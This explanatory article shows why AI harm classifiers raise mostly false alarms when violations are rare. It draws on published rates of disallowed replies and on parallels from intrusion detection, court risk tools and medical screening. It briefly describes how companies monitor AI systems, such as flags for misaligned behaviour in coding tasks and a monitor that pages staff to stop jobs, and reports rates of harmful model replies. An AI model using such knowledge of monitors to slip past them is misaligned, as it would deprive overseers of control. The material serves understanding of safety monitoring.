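# Why harm classifiers raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare

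## What a harm classifier does and how rare violations are

A harm classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for violations of a stated policy and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on these classifiers because human reviewers could not keep up with the volume of conversations. The policies cover subjects such as threats, sexual content involving children, help with weapons and encouragement of suicide. Nearly all conversations with an assistant have nothing to do with these subjects, so even a classifier that seldom errs on harmless text can raise mostly false alarms.

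### From a score to a flag

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a classifier as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. A classifier can also be a larger model or one built for general use. For example, developers give a general language model a written rule and ask it whether a response breaks that rule. This kind of AI judge has error rates, as any classifier does. A list of forbidden words is a cruder classifier.

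A harm classifier usually outputs a number, often its estimate of the probability that the text breaks the policy. Somebody then has to choose the threshold above which text is flagged. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, the researchers had open models such as Qwen judge each comment and recorded the probability that the model gave to a toxic verdict. They set Qwen's threshold so that the share of training comments scoring above it matched the share of toxic comments according to their reference labels, the verdicts that a study treats as the truth. With that threshold, Qwen flagged 7.38% of the comments in a separate sample.

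With a different threshold, the same model would have given a different percentage for the same comments. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. OpenAI describes its own compromise in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches.

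The flag is just a yes or a no, and companies' rules for what happens next vary a great deal.

Some flags are only counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The finding is the number of flags, and a dashboard that plots flags per day uses them the same way.

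Other flags change what the user sees. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai that brings up a banner with helplines and other human support. It is designed to flag fiction about suicide as well as signs that the user may be suicidal, so flagging a novelist's scene is correct under that policy even though nobody is in danger. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics that were flagged as risky to a less capable model. A classifier can also block a request before the answer starts or partway through it. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests blocked before any output only in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest, such as biology.

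Flags can also alert people or change how a user is treated. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that pages staff who can stop a job, and it trained the model to refuse more readily in later conversations with a user who has been flagged as potentially high risk. ChatGPT's version for teenagers alerts parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the non-profit Common Sense Media tested these alerts with more than a dozen accounts and found them late or missing; OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. Companies may also send a flagged case to a reviewer or close the account, so a mistaken flag that would only add to a count in one system can lead to someone losing their account in another.

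A harm classifier has to judge new text, whereas some automated detection only looks for known files. For example, Anthropic finds known child abuse images by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints, and reports matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

### Six measures from one table

Developers test how good a classifier is by running it on items whose status they already know. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless items. A violation is an item that breaks the policy, whether or not the classifier flags it. In practice, developers assign each item to a group by its reference label, which is usually a human reviewer's verdict.

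| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 960 | 1,040 | 2,000 |

The top row gives the *sensitivity*, the share of true violations that the classifier flags, which is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Engineers usually call this recall. The second row gives the *specificity*, the share of harmless items that the classifier does not flag, which is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it does flag, which is 1% here and always equals one minus the specificity.

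In the first column, 950 of the 960 flagged items are violations, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV), also known as precision, is 99%. Anyone deciding whether to believe a flag needs this number. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are violations, here 50%. The *flag rate* is the share of all items that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, which here is 960 out of 2,000, or 48%.

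The false-positive rate, 10 in 1,000 in this table, is easily confused with the share of flags that are false, 10 in 960. The two are close here only because the table's two rows are the same size. Whoever built the test set had good reason to balance it, since measuring sensitivity takes many violations and 2,000 items drawn at random from live traffic might not contain any. But the 99% PPV depends on that even mix as much as on the classifier, and it falls when violations are rarer.

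### What the published figures count

In October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known figures on rare and worrying conversations. They cover three kinds of distress, each measured in two ways.

| Possible sign of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

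The user figures are higher mainly because one alarming message is enough to count a user. If someone sends two hundred messages in a week and one is alarming, that person counts fully toward the user figure, but only one of their two hundred messages counts toward the message figure. The definitions in the suicide row also differ, since the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more broadly.

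A small share of a huge user base is still a lot of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. The article appeared in August 2026 but still used the rate from the previous autumn. Comparable figures from competitors are scarce. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reported that Google had released none for Gemini as of May 2026, and had to assume that OpenAI's rate held for other assistants.

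A person in distress has broken no rule, so these are rates of something a classifier might look for, not rates of violations. The most detailed source on violations is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then checked their forecasts by measuring how often it did so in real ChatGPT conversations. The rates below are per assistant reply, for the GPT-5.4 Thinking model in March 2026.

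| Disallowed content in the reply | Per 100,000 replies | Roughly one in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 900 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 6,300 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 8,800 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 22,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 27,000 |

The eleven categories of disallowed content that the researchers tracked add up to about 0.3% of replies, or less if some replies fall into more than one category. A few months earlier, under GPT-5.1, the rate for sexual content was 53.0 per 100,000, half the later figure. The researchers found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

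The self-harm rate depends on what is counted. OpenAI earlier estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, show signs of suicidal thinking. That is more than ten times the 3.7 per 100,000 in the self-harm row, which counts replies in which the model gave unsafe help. A classifier that screens messages for distress therefore faces a different prevalence from one that screens replies for violations, even in the same product.

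Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts, developers' traffic and anything with a file attached. Someone seeking help with a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the true rates could be higher. The forecasting method also cannot forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

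Failure rates on deliberately hard test prompts can be much higher than the prevalence of violations in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that such error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time on prompts picked because earlier models had failed on them. In live traffic it did so in 0.014% of replies, a rate more than a thousand times lower.

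The other is the flag rate. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had tuned them to catch some harmless requests. A further restriction, which weakened certain answers without telling the user, would affect about 0.03% of traffic by the company's estimate (Fortune, 2026). Both numbers measure how often a safeguard steps in, not the share of users with harmful intent.

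### Most prevalence figures come from classifiers

Nobody reads hundreds of thousands of conversations by hand to find a few dozen violations, so in the study by Williams and colleagues an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model, supplied every label. OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions beforehand, but the researchers note that the measurements may be imperfect. The table above therefore shows how often one classifier flagged replies, which is not necessarily how often violations occurred. The distress figures also come from a classifier. OpenAI's remark about tolerating false positives was about those figures, and it cautioned that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a good deal. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would report a prevalence of about 0.01% even if the thing it was looking for never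 happened.

Something similar happened in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users who abuse chatbots. The researchers searched users' messages with word lists, then had an AI judge check a sample of the hits. A hit counted as correct only if the user was being hostile to the assistant in their own voice, which ruled out quotations, role-play, code and translation requests. For hate speech, 1.3% of the sampled hits were correct. Adjusting for the false hits cut the estimated prevalence of hate speech from 0.010% of messages, or one in 10,000, to 0.0002%, and the researchers dropped the category from their interpretation. The word list for attempts to get round the assistant's safeguards was far more accurate, with 61 of 74 sampled hits correct.

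The researchers also examined 223 messages that a moderation tool had flagged for harassment but their own lists had missed. Only 8.1% contained abuse aimed at the assistant, and most of the others were requests for toxic content. The tool may still have been right to flag those requests, since it was designed to detect something different. A prevalence figure therefore depends on both the detector's accuracy and its definition of a violation.

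So the true rates are uncertain, perhaps by a wide margin for the rarest harms. But published estimates for specific kinds of serious violation mostly fall between one in a few thousand replies and one in a few tens of thousands, far below the 50% in a balanced test set.

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day, each made up of a user's prompt and the assistant's reply. One exchange in 10,000 is a true violation, close to the rate Williams and colleagues measured for help with non-violent wrongdoing. A harm classifier checks every exchange with the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity as the one in the test table.

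## Why most flags are false when violations are rare

At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the assistant's 10 million daily exchanges include 1,000 violations and 9,999,000 harmless exchanges. The classifier flags 95% of the violations, or 950. It also flags 1% of the harmless exchanges, or 99,990.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
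| Total | 100,940 | 9,899,060 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 100,940 flags are right, so the PPV is 0.94%, or about one flag in 106. On the balanced test set, the same classifier had a PPV of 99%. Its error rates have not changed, but there are now almost 10,000 harmless exchanges for every violation, so the 1% of harmless exchanges it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of violations it catches.

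Police in Cardiff ran into the same problem in 2017, when they used facial recognition to look for persons of interest among about 170,000 football fans. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of those flags were false. The false flags were about 1.4% of the faces scanned but 93% of all flags.

### The formula and its odds form

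Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the PPV from the prevalence and the classifier's error rates. Suppose someone picks an exchange at random. The chance of picking a violation that the classifier flags is the prevalence times the sensitivity, or 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095. The chance of picking a harmless exchange that it flags is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. The PPV is the flagged violations divided by everything flagged:

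PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

With the example's numbers, that is 0.000095 / 0.010094, or 0.94% again.

The same calculation is easier to do in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a prevalence of one in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing the flagged violations by the flagged harmless exchanges, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is right. That fraction splits neatly into two parts:

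odds after a flag = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / false-positive rate]

The part on the left is the prior odds, the odds before anyone has seen the flag. The part on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a violation than a harmless item. Here it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 95 gives 95 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 105.

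The odds form separates the prevalence of violations from the classifier's error rates. If the error rates stay the same, a reader can calculate the PPV at a new prevalence without testing the classifier again. The table shows the results for 10 million exchanges at six levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Violations | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 | 50,000 | 99.0% |
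| 10% | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 99,999 | 0.095% |

The PPV drops below half at a prevalence of about 1%, close to the false-positive rate. As a quick check for any classifier, most flags are probably false if violations are rarer than its false-positive rate. Further down the table, each tenfold fall in prevalence cuts the PPV almost tenfold. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured, this classifier's PPV would be about 1.5% for help with violent wrongdoing and 0.35% for unsafe self-harm replies.

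In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured a similar decline on real data. They tested models that detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and other details. They drew hundreds of test sets from one large collection of pages, varying the share of phishing pages between sets. The table gives the PPV of three of their models, each with its threshold set to catch 90% of the phishing pages.

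| Share of pages that are phishing | Text model trained on the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | Simple linear model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% | 60% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.05% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

All three models seem to perform well when phishing pages make up a quarter of the test set. At a base rate of 0.05%, the best model's PPV is six times the linear model's but still below 9%. The best model's results at base rates of 24% and 1% both imply a likelihood ratio of about 120, close to the 95 in the running example. Dalton and colleagues found that several published phishing detectors had been tested on sets that were half phishing. They attribute most of the strong results in the field to unrealistically high base rates.

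### The likelihood ratio wall

The odds formula can also run backwards, from a PPV that someone wants to the classifier they would need. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, did this for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. The likelihood ratio has to be at least:

[target PPV / (1 − target PPV)] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

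For a PPV of 50%, the left-hand part equals 1, so the required ratio is the odds against a violation. At a prevalence of 1%, that ratio is 99. Pollanen calls this the 99-to-1 rule, meaning that a tool must flag true cases at 99 times the rate it flags others for half its flags to be correct. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999, about a hundred times the ratio for the classifier in the running example.

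If the classifier kept its 95% sensitivity, it would need these false-positive rates to reach various targets:

| Target PPV | Likelihood ratio needed | False-positive rate needed | False flags a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3,333 | 0.0285% | 2,850 |
| 50% | 9,999 | 0.0095% | 950 |
| 75% | 29,997 | 0.0032% | 317 |
| 90% | 89,991 | 0.0011% | 106 |

Specificity must therefore be about 99.99%, rather than the example's 99%, for half of all flags to be correct. A test set with 1,000 harmless items is far too small to confirm that specificity. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.0095% would most likely flag none of them, but one with a rate of 0.1% would also flag none more than a third of the time, and its PPV in live traffic would be under 9%.

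The court tools that Pollanen studied have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. In most places, between 2% and 5% of defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony before trial, so a tool would need a ratio of 19 to 49 to reach a PPV of 50%. At a prevalence of 3%, about three-quarters of the flags from a tool with a ratio of 95 would be right. The harm classifier in the running example has a much better ratio than the court tools, but a high PPV is much harder to reach because violations are 300 times rarer than re-arrests at that 3% prevalence.

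"Wall" is a strong word for a relationship that Pollanen acknowledges is standard in epidemiology. The bound holds for every classifier, including a human judge, but it doesn't limit how high the likelihood ratio can be. Pollanen is pessimistic about court tools for a separate reason, arguing that researchers have already studied criminal records extensively and are unlikely to get much more out of them. The text of a conversation may carry a stronger signal, probably more so for some policies than others. For example, it should be easier to distinguish a request for instructions to make a particular explosive from ordinary chat than a threat from a joke.

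Raising the threshold is one way to get a higher ratio from an existing classifier. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the false flags to 500 a day but caught only 500 of the 1,000 daily violations. The PPV would be 50%. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how many harmless exchanges get very high scores. For the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used court tool, Pollanen estimates that a threshold strict enough for a 50% PPV at a 3% base rate would flag very few people and miss most of the true cases.

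Running many checks at once produces more false alarms, because small chances of error add up. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks people for 1,000 suspicious signs, each of which 0.5% of innocent people match by chance, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Almost no innocent person would match a particular 15, but the system counts any 15, so it would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. An assistant might similarly have a separate classifier for each policy. If eleven classifiers each flagged a different 1% of harmless exchanges, together they would flag 11%.

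### Why rescaling the scores does not help

When a classifier's scores are misleading, developers often recalibrate them so that each score matches how often items with that score turn out to be violations. For example, if only 1% of the items that score 0.9 are violations, recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.01. A reviewer can then see how likely a particular flag is to be correct. But Pollanen proved that recalibration cannot improve the trade-off between catching violations and raising false alarms.

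This proof assumes that the conversion never changes the order of the scores, so an item that scored higher than another before still does. If 0.9 becomes 0.01, the items that now score at least 0.01 are exactly the items that used to score at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 on the new scores therefore flags the same items as a threshold of 0.9 on the old ones, so the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and their ratio stay the same. The argument works for any threshold and any conversion that keeps the order.

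The PPV may still seem to improve if the developers recalibrate the scores but forget to move the threshold from 0.9. The classifier would then flag only items with at least a 90% chance of being violations, which might be very few. The developers could have flagged the same items, and missed the same violations, by raising the threshold on the old scores.

Some recalibration methods give a range of neighbouring scores the same new value. This removes the thresholds within that range but does not create better ones. The proof assumes that all scores are converted in the same way. If developers used a different conversion for each language, they could change the order of the items, and therefore the likelihood ratio, because they would be adding information about the language. To raise the ratio, developers have to make the classifier better at ranking violations above harmless text, through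 better training or more information about each case.

### A classifier that never flags is more accurate

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier gets right. In the running example, that is 9,899,960 out of 10 million, or 99.0%. A classifier that never flagged anything would get all 9,999,000 harmless exchanges right and score 99.99%, but it would catch no violations. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) make the same point about predicting cardiac arrests in hospital and other rare events in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*. At a prevalence of 1%, a model that never predicts the event is 99% accurate.

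The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this comparison in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, for tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict how they would fare. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95% of patients recover, for example, a clinician who predicts recovery for everyone is right 95% of the time, so a test has to be right more often than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that published studies of tests "virtually never" reported base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether most of the tests met this standard.

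The classifier in the running example fails that standard. It makes 100,040 mistakes a day, while one that never flags would make 1,000. But counting mistakes this way treats a missed violation as no worse than a false flag. A company might reasonably accept a hundred false flags to catch one person planning an attack, at least if the false flags did little harm.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (*Psychological Science*, 1993), Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. If most patients with a disorder show a sign, people can easily assume that most of those who show the sign have the disorder. Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) offered a more general explanation, supported by a series of studies. People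 tend to predict the outcome that best resembles the case they are judging, with little regard for how common that outcome is. A reviewer might likewise see violent words in a flagged message and forget how many harmless messages contain them.

### Higher sensitivity barely raises the PPV

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He began with a medical test almost identical to the running example. If the test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

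Axelsson then imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With only 70% sensitivity, 58% would still be real. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect sensitivity.

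Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the PPV far more than improving sensitivity can, because the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that already catches 95% of violations can improve its ratio by only about 5% by catching more. Halving the false-positive rate doubles the ratio. In the running example, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 1.9%, and cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. Even if the cut to 0.1% reduced sensitivity to 70%, the PPV would be 6.5%, about seven times its original value. However, the classifier would then miss 300 violations a day instead of 50, and some of those could be serious.

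Axelsson concluded that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% sounds low but produces 100 false flags for every violation in the traffic. When Axelsson checked published results for intrusion detectors, he found that several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined network. Some detectors, mostly those that looked for known attack patterns, came close to the performance the network required, but he thought it was unclear whether they would do as well in the field.

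### The area under the ROC curve

Developers often summarize a classifier with a single number, the area under its ROC curve. The curve shows how sensitivity rises with the false-positive rate as the threshold becomes more lenient. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Developers can conveniently use it to compare classifiers without first picking a threshold.

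The area under the ROC curve does not depend on prevalence, because neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate does. Pollanen gives the example of a model with an area of 0.70. Its PPV would fall from about 70% when half of all cases are positive to about 25% when 10% are, and to about 10% when 3% are.

The area also covers every false-positive rate from zero to 100%, most of which are too high for any company to use. To reach even odds in the running example, the classifier has to work at a false-positive rate below 0.01%. That range is the leftmost ten-thousandth of the chart, so it can contribute at most 0.0001 to the area. One classifier might catch 95% of violations at that rate and another none, and their areas could still differ by less than 0.0001. When Axelsson plotted the best intrusion detectors, he cut off the horizontal axis at 0.01% because the relevant part would have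 been too small to see on a full chart. Pollanen recommends reporting the area together with the likelihood ratio and the PPV at the threshold in use.

### What a flag is still worth

Flags can be useful even when the PPV is below 1%. Here, a flag raises the chance that an exchange is a violation from 0.01% to 0.94%, which is 94 times as high. Reviewers who recognised every violation they read would find about ten in 100,940 randomly chosen exchanges and 950 in the 100,940 flagged ones. To find 950 by reading at random, they would have to read about 9.5 million exchanges.

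An unflagged exchange is about twenty times less likely than average to be a violation. The classifier lets through 9.9 million exchanges, and only 50 of them, or about one in 198,000, are violations.

The 0.94% is also an average over all the flags. An exchange that scores far above the threshold is usually more likely to be a violation than one that barely crosses it. A company can therefore use recalibrated scores to send the most suspicious exchanges to reviewers first, though recalibration cannot make the flags as a whole more reliable.

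Security teams face the same choice about what to do with a weak signal when they use intrusion detectors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are so rare among users, but that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for when to respond. The right response depends largely on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Most fire alarms are false, as *Scientific American* points out, but people put up with them because leaving a building is a small inconvenience compared with dying in a fire.

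For the court tools, Pollanen calculates how many flagged defendants a court would have to detain to prevent one violent offence, which is one divided by the PPV. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, that number is nine. The same calculation for the running example gives 106 flagged exchanges for each violation caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a closer look. But if every flag closed an account, and each came from a different user, the company would shut out about 105 innocent people for every one who had broken the rules.

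## How medical screening deals with the same arithmetic

Doctors who screen healthy people face the same problem, because most of the people they test do not have the disease. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring the harm false alarms cause and looking for ways to limit it.

### Three screening tests

*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman, Arao and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 1.7 million mammograms, which are X-ray examinations for breast cancer, from American clinics between 2007 and 2013. About six in every 1,000 came from women with breast cancer. Radiologists flagged 86.9% of those and 11.1% of the others, so only 4.4% of the flagged mammograms came from women with cancer.

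Prenatal blood tests examine fragments of DNA from the placenta that circulate in the mother's blood. They can screen for an extra chromosome, as in Down syndrome, and for microdeletions, small missing pieces of a chromosome that cause rare disorders. Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, compared one such test with genetic results from 18,289 pregnancies. Only 12 had the 22q11.2 deletion, which can cause heart defects and learning difficulties. The test flagged nine of the 12, along with 29 unaffected pregnancies. An updated algorithm, run on the same samples, flagged ten of the 12 and only nine unaffected pregnancies.

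Galleri, a blood test from the American company Grail, looks for more than 50 kinds of cancer at once. It is a classifier that uses machine learning algorithms to turn chemical markers on DNA fragments into a positive or negative result, according to NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms*. *Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2* (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of people aged 50 and over with no suspicion of cancer. Of the 32,007 participants the researchers could assess a year later, the test had flagged 287, and 173 of those had cancer.

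A larger trial in England, NHS-Galleri, gave similar results. According to its summary for participants, about 1 in 100 people tested positive, and around half of those had cancer. The table below shows more exact figures from CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses*, alongside those for the harm classifier from the running example. The prevalence figures for Galleri follow from the other numbers.

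| Test | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammography | 0.59% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 8 | 4.4% |
| Microdeletion test, first version | 0.07% | 75.0% | 99.84% | 470 | 23.7% |
| Microdeletion test, updated | 0.07% | 83.3% | 99.95% | 1,700 | 52.6% |
| Galleri, PATHFINDER 2 | 1.4% | 39.3% | 99.6% | 109 | 60.3% |
| Galleri, NHS-Galleri | 1.6% | 30.7% | 99.55% | 68 | 52.0% |
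| Harm classifier | 0.01% | 95% | 99% | 95 | 0.94% |

Galleri catches a much smaller share of cancers than mammography does, but its flags are far more reliable, mainly because of its higher specificity. If Galleri wrongly flagged 11.1% of people without cancer, as radiologists do with mammograms, its PPV in PATHFINDER 2 would have been under 5%. The microdeletion test shows the same effect at a much lower prevalence. The update cut its false-positive rate from 0.16% to 0.05%, which accounts for most of the rise in its PPV.

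The harm classifier's likelihood ratio is close to Galleri's, but its PPV is 0.94%, compared with Galleri's 60%, because violations in the running example are almost 140 times rarer than cancer was in PATHFINDER 2.

At specificities this high, very small differences in specificity can change the PPV substantially. The first PATHFINDER study found a specificity of 99.5% and a PPV of 43%, according to OncLive's *PATHFINDER 2 Trial Releases Positive Topline Data for Multicancer Early Detection Test*, though the margin of error on that PPV ran from 31% to 56%. For PATHFINDER 2, Asianet Newsable's *GRAL's Galleri Cancer Test Clears FDA Panel Safety Vote, Splits On Effectiveness* reports a false-positive rate of about 0.15% and a PPV of about 75%, both from the review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It is unclear why these figures differ from the trial's published results.

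### The 2022 warning about prenatal tests

The microdeletion in the table is one of the more common ones. Others affect perhaps one pregnancy in 20,000, and at that prevalence even the updated test would have a PPV of about 8%. Down syndrome is much more common, at roughly one birth in 700, and the FDA puts the PPV of prenatal blood tests for it at about 90%, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Safety Warning Regarding Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* (2022). A positive result for Down syndrome is therefore much more likely to be right than a positive result for a rare microdeletion from the same blood sample.

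In January 2022, The New York Times reported that about 85% of positive prenatal screening results for a group of very rare conditions were false. That April, the FDA issued a warning, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022). According to a summary of the warning by Hayes, a company that evaluates medical technology, some people had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone. The FDA also knew of cases in which a later diagnostic test showed that a flagged fetus was healthy. It advised doctors not to diagnose chromosome disorders from screening tests alone.

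For a condition that affects one pregnancy in 20,000, a test with 99.9% specificity gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time, but at least 95% of its positive results are false. Pregnancy & Newborn's *New FDA Warnings for Prenatal Screening Tests and False Positives* (2022) incorrectly described prenatal tests as "largely inaccurate (up to 85% of the time!)" for very rare conditions, when the 85% was a share of positive results and not of all results.

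### Screening people at higher risk

The simplest way to raise a test's PPV is to use it in a group where the disease is more common. PATHFINDER 2 enrolled only people aged 50 and over. If Galleri had the same error rates in a younger group where cancer was ten times rarer, its PPV would fall from 60% to about 13%. Lung cancer screening is narrower still. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, recommends yearly scans only for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked heavily and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

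The drawback is that screening misses every case outside the chosen group. A non-smoker with lung cancer gets no scan, however accurate the scanner is.

Screening can also lower the prevalence in the group it covers. In NHS-Galleri, participants gave blood once a year for three years. The PPV was 58% in the first round but 52% over all three, according to CLP. It probably fell because the first round found cancers that had built up over several years, leaving fewer to find in later rounds.

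### Confirming with a different kind of test

Before any surgery, a woman with a suspicious mammogram usually has more detailed X-rays or an ultrasound, and a doctor takes a tissue sample only if these still look worrying. In the figures from Lehman and colleagues, about 1,160 out of 10,000 mammograms lead to a recall, and 51 of those women have cancer. Further imaging clears most of the others, so doctors recommend a biopsy for only about 200 women, of whom roughly a quarter have cancer. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope.

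In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each new test multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. This works only if the second test does not tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. In prenatal screening, for example, the blood test analyzes DNA from the placenta, which sometimes has an abnormality that the fetus lacks. A second blood test would probably find the same abnormality and give the same false alarm. Amniocentesis avoids this problem by testing the fetus's own cells, collected from the surrounding fluid, but it carries a small risk of miscarriage.

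Confirming a positive result in PATHFINDER 2 also put a fairly small burden on patients. Galleri predicts where in the body a cancer started, and it was right 91% of the time when it had correctly detected cancer, so doctors knew where to look first. Giridhar and colleagues report that 0.6% of participants had an invasive procedure because of a positive result, and few of these procedures were surgical. People with a positive result still waited a median of 48 days to find out whether they had cancer.

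### Counting the harm from false alarms

A false alarm from a mammogram may mean only an extra appointment, but the chance of having at least one grows with repeated screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) estimated this risk in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis vs Digital Mammography*. Over ten years of digital mammograms, 56% of women screened every year would have at least one false alarm, compared with 38% of those screened every two years. Screening less often is another way to reduce false alarms, but it risks finding some cancers later.

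False alarms can also put people off screening. In *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium Cohort*, Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues (2024) found that about 77% of women returned for their next mammogram after a correct all-clear, compared with about 67% after a false alarm that led to a biopsy recommendation. The women who did not return lost whatever protection later screening would have given them.

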